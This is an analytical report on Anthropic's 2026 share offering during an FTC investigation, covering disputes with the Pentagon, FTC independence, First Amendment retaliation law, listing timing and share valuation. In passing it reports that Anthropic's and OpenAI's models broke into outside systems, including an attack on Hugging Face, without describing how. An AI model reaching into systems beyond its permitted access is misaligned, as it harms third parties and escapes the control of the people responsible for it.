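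Anthropic's warning to investors was partly routine. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on the earlier draft, notes that companies often warn investors about policy changes, and gives SpaceX as an example. But SpaceX was worried about losing government business, while Anthropic warned about how officials might react to its opinions. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

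The S-1 lists the FTC inquiry among the company's open disputes with Washington. Listing it there does not accuse the FTC of acting for political reasons, and there are no prominent reports of Anthropic making that accusation. Curi came closer to making it on 26 October, writing in Axios that the administration's focus on Anthropic "appears to confirm" the warning about disproportionate scrutiny. Curi paraphrased the warning as saying that such scrutiny was likely, but the passages quoted in the press say only that it "could" happen.

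Curi's reading is right only if the FTC treated Anthropic worse than comparable companies and did so because of the company's political positions. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other. For example, the FTC might question Anthropic first simply because Anthropic had published the most about its own failures.

### Anthropic's disputes with the administration

The longest dispute is with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the history from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave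 Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Courts have disagreed about the department's actions. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked a parallel designation under a different statute, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national-security risk.

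Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, there were no prominent reports of a decision on the petition.

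The Commerce Department lifted its June export controls on two Claude models within the month, but Anthropic warned in its S-1 that they could return. Fortune (2026) reports that while Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington arguing against the controls, Hegseth boasted online that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever". His department also announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

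Trump has attacked Amodei personally. In September he called him a "perfect little angel" in a hostile post on Truth Social, his social network.

These disputes are good evidence that powerful officials disliked Anthropic before the FTC sent its demands. The Pentagon also imposed a severe measure on Anthropic soon after the company refused its terms. But neither Hegseth nor the Commerce Department decides whom the FTC investigates. Connecting their hostility to the FTC's investigation would require evidence about the FTC itself.

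### How the FTC treated other AI companies

The main evidence that the FTC treated Anthropic differently is that it has publicly named no other company as a recipient of testimony demands. FTC investigations are usually private, so being named on the day of a share filing put Anthropic at a disadvantage. However, the spokesperson who named Anthropic also told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands. The FTC may therefore have treated Anthropic differently only by confirming its name to a reporter.

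The document demands, by contrast, suggest that Anthropic was not singled out. The FTC sent them to Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day, and according to Curi's source they covered the same subjects. Sending a similar demand to Anthropic's largest rival would make little sense if the FTC wanted to punish Anthropic for its views on safety. The FTC could still have treated Anthropic more harshly in ways that outsiders cannot see, for instance by giving it less time or questioning more senior people.

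Both companies had also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. These incidents give the FTC a nonpolitical reason to investigate, and they explain why it might have started with these two companies instead of every large AI developer. A competitor that had never searched its test records would have had nothing to disclose. Anthropic may therefore have attracted attention partly because it was candid, which would give other developers a reason not to disclose incidents but is different from political targeting.

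The timing is only weak evidence that the FTC did not single out Anthropic. The FTC's plan to question executives was public weeks before the S-1, so the plan was not a response to the filing. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in the winter, so the investigation could still have been a reaction to the company's politics.

The FTC describes the investigation as industry-wide. A senior official told Reuters in September that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, rather than an incident involving Anthropic, had made the investigation more urgent. The official was anonymous and had an interest in presenting the investigation as even-handed, but the matching document demands support this account.

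On the public evidence, the FTC's treatment of Anthropic looks similar to its treatment of OpenAI, though the testimony demands are not enough to confirm whether Anthropic was singled out.

### The FTC's independence from the White House

Congress designed the FTC to have five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms and no more than three from one party. By April 2026, only two members were left, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). Trump had fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, and a third Republican had left for another federal job. There have been no prominent reports since April of a Democrat joining.

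The law allows the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in two lower courts, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the firing stand while it considered the case. It heard arguments that December. At the time of the April hearing, a decision was a few months away, and most legal experts expected the White House to win.

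A win for Trump would let the president dismiss commissioners who refuse an instruction, including one to investigate a particular company. If Slaughter won, that power would be limited, but Democrats would still not have a majority. Either way, the First Amendment would still forbid the FTC from punishing a company for protected speech.

At the April hearing, senators asked Ferguson whether White House officials had asked him to take up or drop cases. He said no, but added that he had discussed policy questions before the FTC with White House advisers. He declined to comment on any conversations with Trump. He testified before the AI incidents became public, so his answers are little help in judging the present investigation. He also told the senators that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". A consumer-protection case about specific incidents would be consistent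 with that statement, even though an investigation of AI testing may look like a change of position.

Ferguson now also has a formal role in the White House's AI policy as co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which criticised Anthropic in October over its models' use of government websites. His two positions make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision about Anthropic reflects the FTC's own assessment or the administration's wider policy.

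The commission's small size also removes some ordinary checks. One commissioner can sign a demand under the existing AI resolution, and the commissioners rule on petitions against it. With no Democrat in office, no commissioner is likely to publish a dissent that reveals a political motive. These facts make targeting easier to carry out and harder to detect, but they apply equally to every company the FTC investigates.

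### What a company must prove to block a demand as retaliation

A company that believes an FTC demand is retaliation can ask a court to block it. The main precedent involves Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social network, had appeared next to antisemitic posts. Musk promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri sent investigative demands, which federal courts blocked. The FTC sent its own demand on 20 May 2025, seeking material including the group's editorial methods, budgets and communications with others.

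The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) sets out what the group had to prove:

- It had engaged in speech that the First Amendment protects.
- The FTC had taken an action serious enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.
- The speech had caused the FTC to take that action.

The third point is usually the hardest to prove, because courts start by presuming that an agency acted in good faith. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, who heard the case first, found in August 2025 that retaliation was probably the "but-for" cause of the demand, meaning that the FTC would not have sent it otherwise. She issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the FTC from enforcing the demand during the lawsuit.

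Timing is another obstacle, because a recipient must normally wait for the FTC to seek enforcement in court before challenging a demand. The D.C. Circuit made an exception for Media Matters because the group had evidence that the demand was already harming its speech. Staff had held back a story about the FTC, and other groups had stopped working with Media Matters. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation calls it "almost unheard of" for a court to block an agency this early.

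The FTC asked the appeals court to suspend the injunction, but the court refused on 23 October 2025, with one of the three judges dissenting. The court stressed that the facts were unusual and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles" before it could win the whole case.

The order only kept the injunction in force during the appeal. *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the judges questioned the FTC's lawyer harshly in April 2026. Media Matters (2026) says it then refused to let the FTC simply drop the appeal, and the two sides settled on 4 May. The FTC withdrew the demand and promised never to send the group a similar one. The settlement left no final appellate decision for Anthropic to rely on.

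The table compares what the courts considered in that case with what is publicly known about Anthropic.

| Point | Media Matters | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected speech | An article whose accuracy the FTC did not dispute | Policy advocacy and public positions on AI safety |
| Hostility inside the FTC | Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts; senior staff he hired had insulted the group | No comparable remarks in press accounts of the investigation |
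| Suspected violation | The demand left out the explanation the law requires | Demand unpublished; Anthropic has disclosed only its general subjects |
| Earlier government action | Two state demands, both blocked by courts | Two Pentagon designations, one blocked and one upheld |
| Harm to speech | Abandoned reporting and lost partners | None reported; the company expects to continue its advocacy |

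Anthropic could easily show that its policy advocacy is protected speech. It would struggle to prove that this speech led to the FTC's demand, because the agency could point to the incidents and to the matching demand it sent OpenAI. Trump's and Hegseth's remarks would help Anthropic only if it could connect them to the FTC officials who decided to send the demand.

Anthropic's public promise to investors that it will keep speaking would also make it harder to sue before the FTC tried to enforce the demand. The test for deterrence asks how an ordinary person would react, so a determined speaker can still satisfy it. But an early suit would require evidence of harm already under way, which is harder to show if Anthropic is still speaking. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports Media Matters' argument that such early challenges became easier after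 a Supreme Court decision in the spring of 2026 in favour of an anti-abortion pregnancy centre. Even if that is right, the decision would help Anthropic get into court sooner but not help it prove a motive.

Other cases show that courts are willing to find retaliation by this administration. Reason's *ABC's victory is the latest in a long line of judicial rebukes* (2026) cites an August Reuters count of 75 rulings against the administration in 93 First Amendment cases. In late November, a judge blocked an early review of ABC's broadcast licences as a probable First Amendment violation. People with strong evidence are more likely to sue, so the count does not mean that most contested government decisions are retaliation. But it makes the suspicion that Anthropic was singled out more reasonable than it would be under an administration with a better record in court.

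The FTC might still sue even if a court blocks its demand. Techdirt, a technology site highly critical of Ferguson, reported that the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit in June 2026, a month after a court found that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. The case for unequal treatment would be weak if the FTC asked both companies the same questions about similar incidents and set similar deadlines. Questions put only to Anthropic about its lobbying, political donations or contacts with critics of the administration would be strong evidence of a political purpose, because those subjects have little to do with protecting consumers.

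A complete, dated list of the people the FTC told to testify would show whether Anthropic's executives were called first, or were more senior than those called from other companies. It would also help to know whether any company with comparable incidents received no demand. The FTC could have good reasons for the difference, such as less harm to consumers, but it would need to explain them.

Even a clear difference in treatment would not prove motive. The best evidence of motive would be the FTC's internal records from the summer and any messages about Anthropic between Ferguson's office and the White House. A staff memo recommending both investigations because of the incidents would support the FTC's account. A White House request to pursue Anthropic, sent before staff had examined the incidents, would strongly support the claim of retaliation.

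Outsiders are unlikely to see these records soon. A petition against a demand would make some of the arguments public, and a retaliation lawsuit could give Anthropic access to internal messages if a judge allowed it. Congress could also ask for the records. Otherwise the public will have to judge by how the investigation ends. A case against Anthropic alone, over conduct that the FTC had excused at OpenAI, would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic was singled out than anything public when the shares were sold.

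## How the investigation and the listing calendar interacted

Anthropic priced its shares seven weeks after the FTC confirmed its investigation and 23 days after the agency sent the testimony demands. Judging whether the investigation changed the pricing date requires knowing what else determined it.

### What fixes a listing date

A company must answer SEC staff's comments before its registration statement can take effect, which can delay an offering. KSL's *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, a Reuters analysis of 22 October, reports that Nscale, an AI infrastructure company, postponed its IPO partly for this reason. Anthropic had been in review since 1 June, and there are no prominent reports that comments delayed its offering.

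The SEC staff's comment letters may show whether the staff asked about the FTC. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024) says staff release their comments and the company's replies no earlier than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect. For Anthropic, the earliest release date is 17 December.

The accounts in an IPO must also generally be less than 135 days old when the registration statement takes effect, so Anthropic could use its accounts to 30 June only until about 12 November. To list on 19 November it needed third-quarter accounts, which it filed on 2 November. It could have used those until mid-February 2027, after which the SEC would have required audited accounts for all of 2026.

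In October, market conditions looked like the biggest threat to the listing date. Interest rates had risen, shares in AI infrastructure companies had fallen sharply, and several of these companies had postponed or paused their offerings. MarketWatch's *Will Anthropic pull off a November IPO?* (2026), published on 23 October, quotes a fund manager who thought Anthropic "could reasonably decide it is better to stay private" for a while. Neither this article nor the Reuters analysis mentions the FTC, though both appeared after its document demands became public.

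### Who could have stopped the sale

An FTC investigation does not automatically let either agency stop a share offering. The FTC would have to persuade a court, and because its investigation concerns consumers, the court would be much more likely to restrict how Anthropic markets Claude than to block a sale of shares.

The SEC can refuse to let a registration statement take effect if it is plainly incomplete or inaccurate, and can suspend one that turns out to be misleading. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets*, Atkins (2026) calls the SEC "a disclosure regulator". An investigation by another agency therefore matters to the SEC mainly because of how the company discloses it in the prospectus.

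The SEC also has some discretion over timing. A company normally asks for its registration statement to take effect at a chosen time, giving two business days' notice, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Rule 461 allows the SEC to refuse such a request if it is investigating the company under the securities laws. The rule does not mention investigations by other agencies.

### The 15 days between filing and roadshow

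A company that starts the process confidentially must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before its roadshow. For a company of Anthropic's size, this requirement comes from an SEC staff policy, *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). Staff review a draft privately only if the company promises in writing to meet the 15-day requirement. The law firm WSGR notes that no statute or regulation requires the policy. But a company that broke its promise could hardly expect the staff to help it meet its chosen date.

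A similar rule in the Securities Act covers "emerging growth companies", which have annual revenue below $1.235 billion. Anthropic was too large to qualify. Its 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'* (Wheatley, 2026).

The 15-day requirement still applied in autumn 2026. Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026) records a May suggestion to shorten or abolish it, but MarketWatch described the requirement as current three days before Anthropic filed.

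Anthropic filed on Monday 26 October and opened its roadshow 15 days later, on Tuesday 10 November, the first day the policy allowed. The testimony demands therefore did not lengthen this stage.

The company kept to that day despite a last-minute problem with the terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026), a copy of the filing sent to banks gave a range of $70 to $80 a share. Anthropic told the banks that the pricing details were wrong, and within hours it filed the range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion* (Parekh, 2026) cites a CNBC report from the first day of the roadshow that the company planned to set the price on 18 November and start trading on 19 November, and it kept to both dates.

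The staff policy also required Anthropic to publish its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow. Anyone can compare them to find out whether the company mentioned the FTC investigation to the SEC before October.

### Earlier target dates

Anthropic's expected listing date moved at least twice in September, before the FTC confirmed its investigation. The first change, which Reuters reported on 4 September, put the roadshow in mid-October. *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (Gulf Times, 2026), which carries the Reuters story, gives no specific reason for the change and says such changes are not unusual. Anthropic was still arranging a $15 billion credit facility, and analysts were due to meet the company afterwards.

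The second change moved the IPO to November. IT之家's *Anthropic计划将IPO推迟至11月，上市估值约2万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the delay to some of Anthropic's advisers, who wanted time to show investors third-quarter results as evidence of its competitive position. The Journal's sources said the company had chosen November before a former researcher's public warning set off a debate about the speed of AI development.

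| Date of report (2026) | Expected public filing | Expected roadshow | Expected listing | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 4 September | Soon after 7 September | | Later in September | MarketWatch, looking back |
| 4 September | Late September | Mid-October at the earliest | Days before the elections of 3 November | Gulf Times |
| 19 September | | | November | IT之家 |
| 1 October | | Week of 9 November | Before Thanksgiving, 26 November | Wheatley |
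| 22 October | As early as late October | Week of 9 November | Mid-November | KSL |
| What happened | 26 October | 10 November | 19 November | Anthropic; Parekh |

These dates are evidence that the FTC did not cause the move to November. The Journal's report came 11 days before the investigation became public. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) and other articles reported the investigation on 30 September. The news did not visibly bring the listing forward either. On 28 September, Reuters expected the company to wait until just after the elections. On 1 October, a day after the FTC's confirmation, Bloomberg gave the week of 9 November, and the roadshow opened that week.

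The investigation had begun by the summer, so Anthropic could have known about it privately before 30 September, and its advisers might have taken it into account when they chose November. No prominent report says they did, and the wish to show third-quarter results is enough to explain the choice.

### The events of 26 October

Curi's report on the testimony demands appeared almost five hours after Anthropic posted a web notice of its S-1. The report came out at 2 p.m., so the FTC must have sent the demands before that time. It is unclear whether the agency sent them before or after Anthropic filed.

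The order of events makes little difference to whether the demands affected the filing date. A public S-1 must be complete when the company files it, with signatures, signed audit reports and the auditors' consent, so Anthropic could not have put one together in response to a demand that arrived that morning. Press reports had also predicted the filing. On 23 October the IPO researcher Jay Ritter told MarketWatch that Anthropic had until late the following week to file if it wanted to list before Thanksgiving.

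Those reports mean the FTC could have known that a filing was close and chosen the day deliberately, but the timing could also have been a coincidence. There were 25 working days from 15 October, the day after the document demands, to 19 November, when trading began. If the FTC had picked one at random, the chance of it being the filing date would have been 1 in 25. The chance of it being the date of the filing, the start of the roadshow, the pricing or the first day of trading would have been about one in six, and any of those would have looked just as deliberate.

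The FTC also chose when to confirm the demands, though its spokesperson may just have been answering a reporter's question. The confirmation affected investors more than the demands themselves did, because the demands would probably have stayed private that day without it.

In its summary of Curi's article, Axios called 26 October Anthropic's "IPO pitch day". The roadshow had not begun, but the description has a narrow legal basis because a company may make spoken offers to investors once it has publicly filed.

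Bloomberg reported on 1 October that Anthropic was planning an investor day before the IPO. It is unclear whether the event took place on 14 October, the day the FTC sent the document demands. If it did, attendees could not have read about the demands in Curi's first report, which appeared at 5 a.m. the next day. The timing would matter only if Anthropic had already received its demand and discussed the investigation with investors without mentioning the demand.

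People betting on the listing date did not seem to expect a delay. On 23 October, prediction markets put the chance of Anthropic going public by the end of the year at about 80%, according to MarketWatch. By 7 November, Polymarket put the chance of a listing by 30 November at 81%, judging by an EconoTimes headline. The public filing probably explains most of the increase in confidence, but the testimony demands clearly did not outweigh it.

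### What executives may say during an offering

US securities law limits what a company can say publicly while it is preparing to sell shares, so that investors rely on the prospectus instead of publicity. Lawyers call a breach of these limits gun-jumping. The limits change as the offering proceeds:

- **Before the public filing.** The company may not offer its shares to the general public. It can publish a short notice with basic facts, as Anthropic did on 1 June under Rule 135. Since 2019 any company has also been able to sound out large investors in private, which is probably how Anthropic could plan investor meetings in September.
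- **Between filing and effectiveness.** Executives may make spoken offers, including at roadshow meetings. Written or broadcast offers must generally take the form of a prospectus or meet special conditions, and an enthusiastic press interview can count as an illegal offer.
- **After effectiveness.** The company can complete its sales. Dealers must still make the prospectus available to buyers for 25 days, in this case until about 13 December, and many companies remain cautious until then.

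Breaching the gun-jumping rules can delay an offering. The software company Salesforce postponed its IPO in 2004 after the New York Times profiled its chief executive during the restricted period. Buyers may also have a year to demand their money back. FindKnowDo's *SEC Pursuing IPO Reform Agenda* reports that Atkins has asked for comments on changing the rules, but there were no prominent reports that the SEC had changed them before Anthropic listed.

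Sworn testimony to the FTC does not break these rules because the witness is answering a government agency in a closed hearing, not offering shares to investors. An executive could therefore testify fully even during the roadshow, and the offering would not be a reason to refuse a question.

The difficulty was in what Anthropic could say publicly. It could confirm that it had received a demand and say that it was cooperating. An executive who told a newspaper that the investigation was baseless and would not hurt the company's growth would be taking a much greater legal risk, because the remark could look like an attempt to sell shares. The FTC could speak more freely about the investigation than Anthropic could during those weeks.

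Roadshow meetings also give large investors an advantage, because they can ask executives about the FTC directly, while most small investors have only the prospectus and the news. Anthropic planned to sell about 20% of the offering to individuals, compared with the usual 5% to 10%, according to Parekh. The prospectus was the fair and legally safer place for executives to say anything important about the investigation.

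### How an investigation can still cause delay

The most direct cause of delay is new disclosure. A company that learns something important after sending out a preliminary prospectus may need to file an amendment, send it to everyone who received the earlier version, and give them time to reconsider their orders. This usually takes only days, but market conditions can worsen in that time.

Disclosing the testimony demands early would have caused almost no delay, because Anthropic already had to file an amendment on 2 November for its accounts and another on 10 November for the price range. Investors did not start placing orders until the roadshow opened, so no one would have had to reconsider an order because of either amendment. A new demand on 16 or 17 November would have been much more disruptive.

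The underwriting banks and their lawyers can also delay a sale. After the final checks, the lawyers normally give the banks a letter saying they know of nothing that makes the prospectus materially misleading. If the lawyers had not seen the FTC's demands, or if an executive had given testimony that conflicted with the prospectus, they might refuse to sign. The banks would then probably postpone the deal.

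The demand on executives' time is the least visible burden. The chief executive and finance chief spend much of a roadshow in meetings, and a witness may need several days to prepare for an FTC hearing, though FTC staff can agree to reschedule it.

None of this visibly delayed Anthropic. The investigation may have created extra work, but the company fitted that work into the existing schedule.

### Reddit's listing in March 2024

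Reddit, the discussion site, faced the same problem with less time before its listing. It published its registration statement on 22 February 2024 and opened its roadshow on 11 March. On 14 March the FTC sent it a letter about an inquiry into how it sold or licensed users' posts for training AI models. Reddit disclosed the letter in an amendment the next day, adding that it did not believe it had engaged in any unfair or deceptive practice. It priced its shares on 20 March, and they began trading on 21 March, as planned.

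Reddit had six days between the FTC's letter and pricing, and investors were already considering their orders. It still updated its prospectus and listed on time. Anthropic had 23 days and had not yet set a price range, so the arrival of the testimony demands alone gave it little reason to delay.

Anthropic's lawyers had more to check than Reddit's, because the FTC had already issued legally binding demands to Anthropic and was asking about the safety of its main product. The FTC had told Reddit that it planned to ask for information about a new and fairly small line of business.

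Reddit's experience also bears on the suspicion that the FTC timed its demands to hurt Anthropic. The agency contacted Reddit during the company's roadshow in 2024, when the FTC had a Democratic majority. FTC staff evidently do not always avoid a company's offering dates, even when there is no political dispute like Anthropic's with the Trump administration.

### Listing during the investigation or waiting

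The best argument for delaying the offering until the investigation ends is that an investigation can produce damaging facts after investors have bought shares. The company could then face a falling share price, a Section 11 lawsuit and an FTC case at the same time. If it waited, investors would know the outcome before buying, and executives would not have to deal with the FTC during a roadshow.

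FTC cases against large companies often take more than a year, and Anthropic did not know when this one would end. Curi reports that the FTC plans to send demands to more organisations, which suggests that it was still gathering evidence in late October.

Delay would also have been risky because Anthropic had $70 billion of computing commitments due within 12 months. Andrew Rocco, a stock strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told MarketWatch that Anthropic needed the capital and would probably find it harder to raise privately. Some Anthropic investors also worried that a large fundraising by OpenAI before the IPO could weaken demand for the shares, according to IT之家.

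A more realistic option was a short delay until Anthropic's executives had testified. The company's third-quarter accounts would have allowed a listing as late as mid-February. But the testimony might not have resolved anything, because it can lead to further questions and the FTC does not have to tell a witness what it has concluded. Market conditions could also have worsened while the company waited.

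Listing in November was therefore reasonable, provided that the prospectus described the investigation accurately and completely. Pausing would have been better if the demands had revealed a specific and serious allegation that Anthropic could not yet assess or explain to investors, but no published account of the demands describes one.

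## How an open investigation enters the share price

Investors react to an investigation long before the regulator decides anything. They estimate how much it could reduce the company's profits and offer less for the shares if the reduction is significant. For Anthropic, most of the plausible losses per share are small compared with the $83 share price. The larger ones come from product changes or lost customers, not from fines.

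### What an investigation can cost shareholders

The simplest estimate is:

Expected cost per share = probability of an outcome × loss to the company ÷ number of shares

Anthropic said in its 10 November filing that it would have 13,086,672,593 shares outstanding after the offering, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The table applies the formula to about 13.1 billion shares and the $83 offering price. All the probabilities and losses in the table are invented for illustration.

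| Outcome | Probability | Loss to the company | Expected cost per share | Share of $83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal fees | Certain | $100 million | Less than $0.01 | 0.01% |
| Penalty | Certain | $5 billion | $0.38 | 0.46% |
| Penalty | 20% | $5 billion | $0.08 | 0.09% |
| Product limits that permanently cut revenue by 2% | 25% | 2% of value | $0.42 | 0.5% |
| Severe limits and lost customers | 5% | 20% of value | $0.83 | 1% |

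**Penalties and legal fees** are the easiest costs to estimate and probably the least important. Treating a $5 billion penalty as certain likely overstates the cost, given the limits on FTC fines for a first violation. A later payment also costs less in today's money. If investors want a 10% annual return, $5 billion due in two years is worth about $4.1 billion now, or 32 cents a share.

Limits on products, such as the design changes Anthropic warned of in its S-1, can cost shareholders more than a penalty because they reduce profits year after year. If the company's value moves in proportion to its revenue, a permanent 2% loss of revenue takes 2%, or $1.66, off the share price. That is more than four times what the $5 billion penalty would take off.

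Anthropic could lose customers even if the FTC never brings a case, because a cautious buyer can move to a competitor at any time. Losing large businesses would hurt it most. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year.

Customers did not visibly rush to leave Anthropic in October. The company's run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, rose from roughly $71 billion in late September to about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026). The FTC confirmed its investigation and sent both rounds of demands in that period. Sales might have grown faster without the investigation, and large customers often take months to change suppliers, so the increase rules out only a quick, large loss of business.

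An investigation takes up management time. An executive who spends a week preparing testimony has a week less for customers or hiring. The effect on profits could be anything from negligible to serious, depending on what else needed attention that week, and outsiders have no good way to estimate it.

**A higher required return** is the most disputed cost. Investors may pay less for a share with uncertain prospects because they want a higher return for holding it. A standard formula values a share by dividing next year's cash flow by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. With a required return of 10% and growth of 6%, the share is worth 25 times next year's cash flow. Raising the required return to 10.1% lowers the multiple to about 24.4 and takes about $2 off an $83 share.

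Finance theory gives a reason to doubt that an FTC investigation raises the return investors require. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can spread the risk of one legal case and should not need extra return for it. This argument is weaker if the case is part of a broader move to regulate AI, because such a move could hurt many of the investor's shares at once. Analysts would also count the same risk twice if they both reduced expected profits and raised the required return to account for it.

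By the same formula, investors would need to expect a loss of about $109 billion to justify a 10% discount, or $8.30 a share. No plausible FTC penalty comes near that, so they would have to believe that the investigation could badly damage sales of Claude.

### Why published valuations differ

News reports on 10 November gave values for Anthropic ranging from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) gave about $1.3 trillion.

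Most of the difference comes from the share count. The lowest figure matches the 13.09 billion outstanding shares multiplied by $74, the middle of the price range. The highest matches about 18 billion fully diluted shares multiplied by $78, the top of the range. A fully diluted count adds shares the company has not yet issued, such as those under options and employee awards.

Bot Mutiny added the options and employee awards listed in the filing and reached only 15.9 billion shares. Amazon's notes, which convert into 1.84 billion shares, probably explain most of the remaining gap. In *Anthropic, Adding it Up: What Each Buyer Received*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) valued Amazon's claim at about $152.8 billion at the offering price.

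The number of outstanding shares rose a little when Anthropic enlarged the offering. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, quotes a Dow Jones figure of $999.5 billion for the company's value when the shares touched $75.61, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. On that count, the $5 billion penalty still costs 38 cents a share. On the fully diluted count it costs 28 cents, because the loss is spread over more shares. A loss expressed as a percentage of the company's value lowers the share price by the same amount on either count.

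### From $965 billion to the December price

Anthropic's last large private funding round before the offering valued it at $965 billion. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, dates the round to 28 May and gives a price of $589.01 a share. Those shares were larger than the ones offered at $83. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) uses a price that works out at about $58.90, a tenth of the May figure, so Anthropic had apparently split each share into ten.

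On that basis, the offering price was about 41% higher than the price in May. Headline valuations give a less reliable comparison because the rise from $965 billion is about 14% if the later figure counts only outstanding shares and about 55% if it is fully diluted.

Between the funding round and the offering, the public had only estimates of Anthropic's value. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that private trades in July implied a value of $1.2 trillion, but that almost nobody was willing to sell. By mid-September people were discussing $2 trillion, the figure in the headline of *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. Parekh reports that the high end of expectations later fell to $1.5 trillion, and that major investors pushed for about $1 trillion after technology shares dropped following the midterm elections.

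The table shows the prices from the roadshow onward. The values from 18 November are approximate because they use rounded counts of about 13.2 billion outstanding shares and 18 billion fully diluted shares.

| Date (2026) | Price per share | Value, outstanding shares | Value, fully diluted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 November, price range | $70 to $78 | $916 billion to $1.02 trillion | $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion |
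| 18 November, offering price | $83 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| 24 November, low | $75.61 | $1.0 trillion | $1.36 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.08 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 4 December | About $120 | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The December price comes from Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which put the shares about 45% above the offering price.

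### What research says about investigations and share prices

Economists usually measure the effect of legal news on a share price with an event study. They compare the share's move on the day of the news with the move they would expect given how the market moved, and treat the difference as the effect of the news. The method works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else important happens to the company that day.

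European competition cases offer some of the clearest evidence on the investigation stage, because officials often begin with a surprise inspection. *The Impact of European Antitrust Policy* (Günster and van Dijk, 2016) studied 253 companies in 118 cases between 1974 and 2004. Shares fell by about 5% around the inspection and about 2% around the final decision. *The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation* (Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta, 2013) found a smaller fall of about 3% at the inspection. Fines explained less than a tenth of the total loss in value, and the paper suggests that most of the loss probably came from the end of profitable illegal conduct.

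A fall of 3% to 5% would take about $2.50 to $4.15 off an $83 share. That estimate is probably too high for Anthropic, because a company in a cartel may lose the extra profit it made by fixing prices, and nobody has accused Anthropic of anything similar. The demands were also less of a surprise than a raid, because the FTC had told the press weeks earlier that it planned to question executives.

Accounting fraud produces much larger losses. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that faced SEC enforcement between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the estimated loss from damaged reputation was more than 7.5 times all the penalties combined. Those results have little bearing on the FTC's investigation, which does not concern Anthropic's accounts.

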